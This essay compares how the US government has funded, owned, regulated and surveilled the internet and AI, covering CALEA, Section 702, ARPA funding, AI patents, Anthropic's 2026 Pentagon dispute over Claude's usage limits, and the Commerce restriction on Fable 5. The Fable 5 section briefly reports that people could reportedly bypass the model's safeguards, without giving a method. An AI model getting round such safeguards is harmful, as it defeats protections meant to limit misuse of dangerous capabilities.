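As NSF prepared to close its backbone, Congress gave the police more power over communications companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) became law on 25 October 1994, six months before the backbone closed (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, 2009). It requires telephone companies and equipment makers to design their systems so that investigators with legal authority can tap them. A House report on the bill said that internet providers would be exempt.

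The exemption lasted about ten years. In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband and internet telephone services. The law allowed the FCC to treat a company as a telephone carrier if its service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, a provision the FCC had never used. The FCC reasoned in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) that people in 1994 had reached the internet by dialling over a telephone line, so broadband had replaced part of what the line was used for. It gave providers until May 2007 to comply. A federal appeals court upheld the rule two to one, according to DWT's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006).

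This gave the state a kind of control it had not used when it was paying for the backbone. NSF's acceptable use policy had limited what traffic the network could carry, while the 2005 rule set design requirements for networks that private companies had built with their own money.

Intelligence agencies gained even more. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency was collecting messages from large internet companies, including Google and Microsoft, and copying traffic from the internet backbone with the help of telephone companies. Much of this relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008. The government can use it to make phone companies and internet providers give access to communications crossing the backbone, and to make email providers hand over messages from particular addresses (Grayer, 2026, *FISA*). The targets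 must be foreigners abroad, and they number nearly 350,000 a year, according to KIOS's *Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy tool* (2026). The government also collects messages from Americans who write to these targets.

Within 13 years of giving up the internet backbone, the government could order the backbone's new owners to help search its traffic. Congress can still take such powers away. By 12 June 2026, Section 702 was about to expire because attempts to extend it had failed amid opposition from both parties (Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026)). Lawmakers disagreed about what a lapse would stop.

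### Public money for AI

The same ARPA office funded both ARPANET and much of early AI research. ARPA opened it in 1962 to support computing, and its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, thought AI would be essential to military command systems. Lawrence Roberts, who designed ARPANET there, also started a large programme on speech recognition. Because the two technologies shared a funder and some managers, it is hard to say that one began with the state and the other with the market.

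AI began largely with private support, though the Air Force paid for some early work. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) traces the field to Claude Shannon, who wrote two papers on computer chess at Bell Laboratories in 1950. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. Two of the participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, came to present work, nearly all of it funded by the Air Force, on a program that could prove theorems in logic. IBM lost interest in AI after an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for the field.

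ARPA then turned a few small projects into an academic field. It concentrated its money on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and asked for few practical results for the first ten years or so. This changed after 1969, when Congress barred the Pentagon from funding basic research without a direct military use. Roberts's speech programme, which began in 1971 with funding of $3 million a year, ended after five years because some managers thought it had missed its goals.

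DARPA made its largest commitment in 1983, when it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on the Strategic Computing programme. It wanted an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60% of the money went to industry. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Adjusted for inflation, the 1988 figure is roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in a week.

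Contractors struggled to meet the programme's most prominent targets. Several companies had started making expensive computers for AI programs, but that business collapsed when ordinary workstations improved. Government interest in powerful computers shifted towards problems such as weather modelling. But DARPA's renewed support for speech recognition helped companies such as Dragon Systems, which sold a popular dictation program in 1997.

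The council calls the returns on federal AI spending "clearly enormous", although it admits that the benefits are hard to measure. It was writing a report on the value of government support for computing, so some enthusiasm was to be expected. Its assessment is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because much of the money in the 1980s went to expert systems, which follow rules written by people, whereas today's leading models are neural networks, which learn from data.

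Neural networks had public money too, though less of it came from ARPA. The US Navy's research office paid for the perceptron, an early learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. The same office helped fund the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the method developers still use to train neural networks. Public support also came from outside the United States. From 2004, a Canadian research institute with government funding supported a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, when few others were interested.

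The cancelled speech programme may have been closer to today's language models than anything in Strategic Computing. Most of its researchers tried to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, instead used statistics, including how likely one word was to follow another. Their method soon outperformed the others, and they later founded Dragon. Modern language models are far more complicated, but they also learn how likely each possible next word is.

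### What the patents add

In *The direction of technical change in AI* (2021), Iori, Martinelli and Mina tried to measure the government's influence using 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Only 3.1% of these had direct government funding, but 27.8% had at least an indirect link, mainly because they cited a patent that was directly funded.

The researchers followed chains of citations from the oldest patents to the newest and counted how many chains passed through each patent. A patent with 10 chains leading to it and 20 leading on from it scores 200. A patent with few direct citations can still score highly if the patents that cite it prove important. Patents with government backing scored more than three times as high as others, after allowing for the field, the number of inventors and similar differences. The gap was widest in the early years and narrowed as private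 investment grew.

These results deserve some caution because government-backed patents did slightly worse than others by the usual measure, the number of direct citations. Agencies may also have picked the most promising subjects, in which case their patents would have scored well without the funding. One of the study's checks for this implies that government funding multiplied a patent's score by more than a quadrillion, which can't be right. The study is good evidence that publicly funded inventions were important in the history of AI, but weaker evidence that the funding made them important. It offers little evidence about large language models, which had barely begun to appear in patents by 2019.

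### What was private

Companies paid to make neural networks enormously larger, the step that produced frontier AI, and no American agency ran a comparable project. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. OpenAI's first transformer model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI between the two releases.

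Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, says the relationship between state and industry "has been inverted" in AI, because the government is now a customer rather than a sponsor. She contrasts this with the microchip, which the Air Force paid Texas Instruments to produce at scale, but acknowledges the decades of federal research behind AI. Her description fits the years since 2017 well, but it would be wrong for 1965 or 1985.

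Companies also hired people whose training the public had paid for. From 1973 to the late 1990s, federal agencies funded about 70% of computer science research at American universities (National Research Council, *Lessons from History*, 1999). Google bought the company that Hinton had set up with two of his students in Toronto, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI. The commercial internet began in much the same way, when people who had run publicly funded networks left to start PSI and UUNET.

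### The five kinds of involvement compared

For the internet, the government's role changed as follows:

| | ARPANET, 1969–1984 | NSFNET, 1985–April 1995 | Since May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | ARPA paid for almost everything | NSF, states, universities and companies shared the cost | Companies pay for the networks; agencies fund some research |
| Own | ARPA bought or leased the equipment | Contractors owned the backbone | Companies own the backbone; the military keeps its own network |
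| Operate | Contractors, then a defence agency | Merit and its partners, for NSF | Companies |
| Restrict access | Government work only | Research and education only | Open to the public |
| Buy | The government was almost the only customer | The government was the main customer | The government is one customer among many |

For AI, it looks like this:

| | 1962–2016 | 2017–September 2022 | Since October 2022 |
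|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | ARPA paid for most research at first; companies' share grew later | Companies paid for large models; agencies still funded universities | Companies pay for nearly everything at the frontier |
| Own | Some patents and research equipment | No stake in a leading developer | Part of Intel, but no stake in a leading developer |
| Operate | Universities and contractors did most of the work | Companies ran the models | Companies run the models, some of them on military networks |
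| Restrict access | Few rules aimed at AI | Few rules aimed at AI | Chip export controls and a temporary limit on one model |
| Buy | Military prototypes | Small contracts, such as Project Maven | Contracts worth up to $200 million each |

Funding for both technologies shifted from the government to companies, about 20 years later for AI than for the internet. The current administration has not tried to change this. In 2026 the president proposed cutting NSF's budget from $8.75 billion to $4 billion, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). The Genesis Mission puts new public money into AI for science, but companies still pay to develop the frontier models it uses.

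The history of who operated each technology doesn't support the idea of opposite paths either. The government ran part of the internet through contractors until the handover of 1995. It has never run a frontier AI service for the public, so AI has no counterpart to that handover, although the Pentagon's plan to build its own AI computers could eventually change that.

The story does hold for restrictions on access. Most people could not legally use the internet at first, but eventually almost anyone could join. AI researchers worked for decades under few rules specific to their field, until the government restricted the chips they needed. Even here the internet fits the pattern imperfectly, because the government limited exports of encryption until 2000 and had final approval over changes to the top-level list of domain names until 2016.

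Ownership and buying fall in between. The state owns shares in a chipmaker, which is a small step towards owning AI, but it has no stake yet in any company that builds the leading models. Its purchases of AI are growing, whereas its importance as a customer of the internet fell as the public came online. But AI companies still earn most of their money elsewhere, so the government matters far less to them than it did to ARPANET's contractors.

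Wiretapping and surveillance are the state's most important power over the internet today, but they do not fit any of the five kinds. The government can listen to a network without funding, owning, operating or buying it, and without keeping anyone else out. By the five kinds alone, the state had largely left the internet by 1996.

### Whether only mass use matters

A defender of the simple story could reply that the early decades are irrelevant. Few people cared who controlled ARPANET in 1975, because few people could use it. Control of a technology begins to matter when the public depends on it, which happened in the mid-1990s for the internet and after ChatGPT appeared for AI. At that stage the government was leaving the internet but becoming more involved in AI.

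The point about public dependence is reasonable, and it explains why we can learn little from a 1960s research grant about who can stop a model's release today. But it does not make the two histories opposites, because companies were already in charge of both technologies when most people first used them. Households bought internet access from private firms, and ChatGPT came from a private firm too. Public money was also still helping the internet spread, since NSF had funded the work behind Mosaic, the 1993 browser that made the web easy to use (NSF).

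When the government closed the internet backbone in the mid-1990s, it was also bringing in CALEA, a wiretap law, and defending its limits on encryption, so it was not simply leaving the internet either. It did not apply CALEA to internet providers until 2005, ten years after the backbone closed, whereas the chip controls came shortly before ChatGPT. The defence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original, that the government intervened much sooner in commercial AI than in the commercial internet.

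Mass use is also a less useful dividing line for AI than for the internet. The internet's backbone changed hands once, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Officials worry most about models the public doesn't have yet, as they did with Mythos, and each new model gives the government another chance to step in before anyone depends on it.

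## Whether the government can overrule an AI company

In 2026 the US government twice tried to make Anthropic act against its wishes. In February the Pentagon demanded that it lift two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department told it to keep foreigners from using its two newest models without permission, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Much of the difference is legal, because American officials have strong powers to stop a company from selling something but much weaker ones to make it supply something on their terms.

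### The Pentagon's contract and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the public one. This policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human in charge. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

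In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Congress had written surveillance law before AI could do so much with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

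Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who negotiated for the government, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company during an operation to get an exception. If so, his objection was reasonable, since no commander would want to depend on that call. But the California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in military decisions beyond the limits themselves.

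On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military can't do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

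The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban could have destroyed Anthropic, because Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply much of its computing power.

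Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, the first time the government had done this to an American company, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations, two rulings

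A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems without going through the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
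| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in early December | Struck down | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under a law Congress passed in 2010 to deal with hidden sabotage, such as malicious code in a component. Anthropic had argued openly about the terms of a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why a milder measure, such as ending the contract, would not have been enough. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it, and he did so while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

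The government's reasons had changed too. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. He dropped this claim a week later, and government lawyers eventually argued that the company might slip something harmful into a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same.

She also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. In his four-page assessment, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic. Lin cancelled the designation and barred most of the agencies that Anthropic had sued from carrying out Trump's order. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI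 supplier.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. In September, two of the same three judges upheld it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that this counts as manipulating the product even if the company means well. He wrote that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

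National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority also found it reasonable for Hegseth to cut ties with Anthropic completely, because checking every military use of Claude would have been slow and expensive. Given the urgency, the majority reasoned, the government could wait until after the designation to let Anthropic respond. The judges found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's campaigning on AI safety for years and acted only when the contract talks failed.

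Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only acts that are similarly hostile or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. Lawyers have suggested that a cloud company could count as a risk for cutting off customers who don't pay, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the same possibility for a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

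The courts' readings of the two laws don't conflict, because the laws are worded differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. On free speech, however, the courts disagreed about the same events. Lin's argument is stronger, because Michael finished his assessment the day before the designations, and it is hard to see why he listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press if it played no part.

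The Pentagon has a good case for replacing Claude that does not depend on any of this. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the armed forces face uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not justify stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

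Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

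For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may still use Claude. Contractors have trouble telling what the ban covers, such as whether it includes a payroll program that runs on Claude, and National Law Review expects some to drop all Anthropic products to be safe.

Neither side has softened. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He complained that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in the court record.

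### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos in April without any official requiring it to. It briefed several agencies and later gave some of them access. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some AI abilities are too dangerous for an ordinary product launch. Anthropic did concede this, but a company can believe that a model needs controls and still want to set them itself.

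The conflict came with Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that Anthropic released in early June. To limit misuse, Anthropic routed most questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the letter required government permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed permission. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

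Officials worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use abilities Anthropic had meant to block. A "trusted partner", which CNN learned was Amazon, had told them this was possible (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Other companies raised similar concerns, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that people could do much the same with other public models. The government released no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

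On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reported. He lifted the restrictions on both models four days later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, the company promised to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones.

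Ghaffary and Eastland call this the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time. They also report doubts about whether export law can regulate access to a model. No judge considered the question, because Anthropic negotiated and the restriction ended within three weeks. That month, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

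### Amazon and the other cloud companies

Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Its customers might have suffered if criminals had misused Fable 5, so it had a legitimate reason to raise the alarm. Amazon also competes with Anthropic by developing its own models, although nothing in the public reports suggests that it acted for that reason.

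The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, since a few of them run the computers that developers use to train and sell their models. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin doubted that Anthropic could slip in a harmful version of Claude, partly because the military and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it for use. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have done much of its damage by forcing cloud companies to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

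In the Fable 5 case, though, Amazon acted more like an informant than a regulator. It could presumably have stopped offering the model to its own cloud customers, but Anthropic would still have sold it directly, and only the government could get it withdrawn everywhere.

### What the government's legal powers can compel

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government make a company work for it. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Congress passed it during the Korean War with heavy industry in mind, and presidents have since used it to expand aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

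Those were orders for existing goods, or for more of them. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the product at all. Anthropic could have made both arguments. Its two limits were terms of sale, though the government could have replied that they weren't regular terms because Anthropic had negotiated them specially for the military. And if Claude refused a task because of its training, the Pentagon would have needed a different model, which Anthropic could have said it didn't supply. jhallard notes that it is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make a new product even when officials can describe it exactly, like a ventilator. Nobody can specify a retrained model's behavior that exactly in advance.

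Export law works faster because officials can restrict a product by letter, and the 2018 export control law exempts their decisions from most of the usual court review. To challenge a decision in court, a company would have to argue that officials had gone beyond their legal authority altogether or violated the Constitution. Export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why the letter about Fable 5 applied to Anthropic's own staff. It is less clear that someone who queries a model on a company's server has received any technology. Export law gives officials no power over sales to Americans. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users, and a company that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving them.

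A supply-chain designation takes business away from a company but cannot force it to do anything, so it works as a threat against companies that need the business. The appeals court has made the threat easier to use, since the Pentagon no longer has to show that a supplier means harm. But the Pentagon's lawyers have admitted that this power does not cover a contractor's unrelated dealings with the company.

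Emergency powers are narrower than they sound. The main one, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets a president block transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, so it is poorly suited to controlling an American company's business at home. A 1934 law lets a president take control of communications networks in wartime, but it is unsettled whether that includes a data centre running AI models.

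Presidents cannot fill such gaps by themselves. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Anthropic cited this case against Trump's order to federal agencies. Lin rejected the argument because the company had not shown that a president lacks the authority to tell agencies which products to stop using. The 1952 ruling therefore protects an AI company's property much better than its government contracts.

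Congress could authorise a seizure, but it would have to fund compensation for the owners. The government might try to take only a copy of the model weights, which ought to be cheaper, but it might still owe compensation because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. jhallard estimates that a model obtained by force would no longer be among the best within a quarter, and it would still have any refusals its maker had trained into it.

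### What the government got

The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from other companies but not from Anthropic, which it punished for refusing. Anthropic says the punishment has cost it billions of dollars in business. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic's total revenue kept growing, and the appeals judges doubted that the designation had done it much harm, since its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the ban.

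The collapse of the talks also hurt the Pentagon, which had to replace a system it had been relying on in combat. Claude had reportedly helped in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. CNBC reported that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

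The designation may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller supplier that earned half its income from the Pentagon could not refuse the way Anthropic did, and might now comply before anyone threatened it.

For Fable 5, the government got an 18-day delay and some promises. The promise to work on standards for future models could prove more valuable than the delay because, like the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order, it gives officials a reason to be involved in the next release.

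Anthropic probably gave way in June because it had more to lose than in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon was a small customer, but the Commerce Department's letter had stopped sales of Anthropic's newest product around the world. Suing might not have been quicker. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic got its first court order against the government 17 days after filing suit, and the Fable 5 restriction lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department's demand was also easier to accept. Anthropic already wanted strong safeguards on its models, whereas Amodei had said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for.

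### NSF's contract and the Pentagon's

NSF controlled the internet's backbone through a contract, so it needed none of these powers. It wrote the acceptable use policy, which companies complained was too strict, whereas Claude's usage policy was written by the supplier and the government complained about it. NSF could also change its terms by letter, as it did for ANS in 1990, or by asking for new bids.

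NSF was also the backbone's main customer, so its terms applied to nearly everyone who used the service. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic covered only the military's use of Claude. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon had the right to cancel that contract, but Anthropic would still provide Claude to all its other customers under its own rules.

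## Whether the starting point decides who ends up in control

NSF gave up its power about ten years after it began planning its network, even though the contrast between its contract and the Pentagon's suggests that whoever starts a technology will end up controlling it. A technology's origins can therefore matter in the long run only if they still affect events after the founder has left. The usual explanation of how they might is path dependence, in which early choices make it increasingly hard to switch to an alternative, until changing course becomes impractical.

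### Why early choices are hard to reverse

Railway tracks are a standard example. More than half the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the English engineer George Stephenson kept the width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, though engineers have usually preferred something wider. The width has outlasted all the original equipment because railways replace their tracks and trains at different times, and each new piece has to fit the old ones. Puffert's *Path Dependence* lists three conditions that the economist Paul David thought produce this result: the parts have to fit together, a method becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the investment is hard to undo.

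Chance can decide which technology wins. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two competing technologies, A and B, with half of buyers preferring each. In the version Puffert gives, buyers get a benefit of 10 from their favourite and 8 from the other, and every purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. People buy their favourite at first, so the random order in which they arrive decides which technology gets ahead. If A leads by more than 20 purchases, it is worth more than B even to people who prefer B, so everyone buys A from then on.

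A small subsidy for B could have changed the result early on, but would do nothing once A was far ahead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that the winner need not be the more efficient technology. But the model supports the claim about origins less than it might seem to, because an early lead decides the outcome and either technology can get one.

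Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political arrangements are even harder to reverse than technologies. Both are expensive to set up, and people learn to work with them, benefit from doing what others do, and expect others to continue. Political arrangements also face little competition, politicians rarely plan far ahead, and lawmakers often design rules to be hard to change. Critics of path dependence, chiefly the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, reply that if a better alternative exists, someone can make money by moving people to it. Pierson accepts that this is partly true in markets, but points out that nobody can patent a better political institution.

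### Open protocols and closed models

TCP/IP, the set of rules that ARPA and NSF chose for their networks, meets all three of David's conditions. Computers have to use the same rules to communicate, each new user makes the network more useful to the rest, and companies have bought equipment and trained engineers to suit it. Even replacing part of it has been slow. In 1995 engineers published a new version of the internet's addressing system, IPv6, because the old one would run out of addresses. *Internet Traffic 2009-2019* (Labovitz, 2019) reports that IPv6 carried only about 20% of traffic in 2019 and that its share had stopped growing. Its share has grown since.

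Expectations also help keep the protocol in place. In *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, David (1994) argues that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. Engineers expect other people's equipment to use TCP/IP, so they build for it, which makes the expectation come true. Since no company owns the protocol, none has been able to charge everyone else for a licence to use it.

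The internet's public origins had a lasting effect, but only because ARPA and NSF chose an open protocol. France's Minitel also had public backing, but it was closed.

The equivalent argument about AI is that private companies built frontier models to sell, so they kept the weights secret, and this gets harder to reverse every year. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but the following year it sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights. Leading developers now need the income from selling access to pay for computing and satisfy investors. Anthropic, for example, could hardly pay for the computing it has ordered if it gave its best model away.

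This argument explains the companies' behaviour better than their customers'. Switching models can be easy, because people instruct them all in ordinary language. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees towards cheaper models, including Chinese ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. Arthur's model also leaves out patented methods and trade secrets, whose owners can set prices. An AI company doesn't have to rely on luck for an early lead, because it can sell below cost until customers depend on it.

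Private origins don't always produce closed models either. Meta, Google and Microsoft have published the weights of some models, as have DeepSeek and other private Chinese developers. The best evidence that public origins favour openness comes from smaller projects. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi began publishing the weights of its Falcon models in 2023, and Swiss public universities released a model in 2025 along with its training data and code. None of these models was at the frontier, so releasing them didn't mean giving up the income that frontier developers earn by keeping their models closed.

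### How a few platforms came to dominate an open network

The rival explanation is that costs, network effects and competition policy determine how concentrated control of an industry becomes, whoever started it. A service with high fixed costs gets cheaper per user as it grows, and a social network is more useful to people when more of their friends are on it. The Internet Society's *Consolidation in the Internet Economy* (2019) attributes the power of the large platforms to network effects, huge stores of user data, agility and freedom from regulation.

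Open protocols did not prevent this. Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that such protocols may be necessary to keep control dispersed but are not enough on their own. Anyone can run an email server, for example, but fighting spam is so much trouble that most people use a large provider. The owner of a small server can do little if a large provider's filters reject its mail. The web also seemed likely to disperse control, but large sites came to dominate social networking and online shopping by using network effects and laws that stopped rivals from connecting to their services.

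Traffic is a reasonable measure of the change. In *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues (2010) collected data from 110 network operators and found that the 150 largest sources produced 30% of the traffic between networks in July 2007 and more than 50% in July 2009. About 30,000 networks produced the rest. Google supplied 5%, and had moved most of its video and search traffic from other companies' backbones to its own fibre.

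Concentration has stayed high since then without rising steadily. Six American companies (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Netflix) generated almost 57% of traffic, according to Light Reading's *Sandvine report reveals app complexity and video everywhere* (2022). Their share was 48% in the first half of 2022, according to Señal News' *What percentage of internet traffic do technology giants generate*. By early 2025, the same six plus Disney and TikTok accounted for more than half, according to AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025). All three figures come from customers of a single supplier, Sandvine, which is now called AppLogic Networks.

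Traffic figures exaggerate the importance of video, since one film can use more data than years of email, but a ranking by popularity gives a similar result. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon owned nine of the ten most popular internet services of 2025, and the other was TikTok, according to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites.

Competition policy contributed to this. Three of those nine services (YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp) began as independent companies, and American regulators let Google and Meta buy them. Blocking Meta's two purchases at the time would have been much simpler than undoing them later. The government sued to undo them in 2020, but a judge ruled against it in November 2025.

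The Technology Policy Institute's *Internet Peering and Transit* (2012) defends the lightly regulated internet. It points out that the five largest bandwidth providers carried only about a third of US international capacity, and that newcomers such as Google and Comcast had entered the top ten. This is good evidence that the old backbone companies lost their dominance. But Google already dominated search and Comcast was a large cable company, so control of the backbone became less concentrated partly because companies with power in other markets built their own networks.

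The two explanations overlap more than their supporters suggest, because in Arthur's model, network effects help make early choices hard to reverse. They differ on which early events mattered. The internet's start as a public project determined which protocol everyone uses, but it had little to do with who runs the largest services. Those companies got ahead years after the government had withdrawn, and then became hard to catch.

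### How China steers companies it mostly does not own

China is a useful comparison because its government can overrule companies much more easily than the American government can. Its internet also began with public institutions. A network linking the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two universities made the country's first full internet connection in 1994, and state-owned telephone companies still run the main networks. Private firms such as Tencent and Alibaba built the most popular services. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

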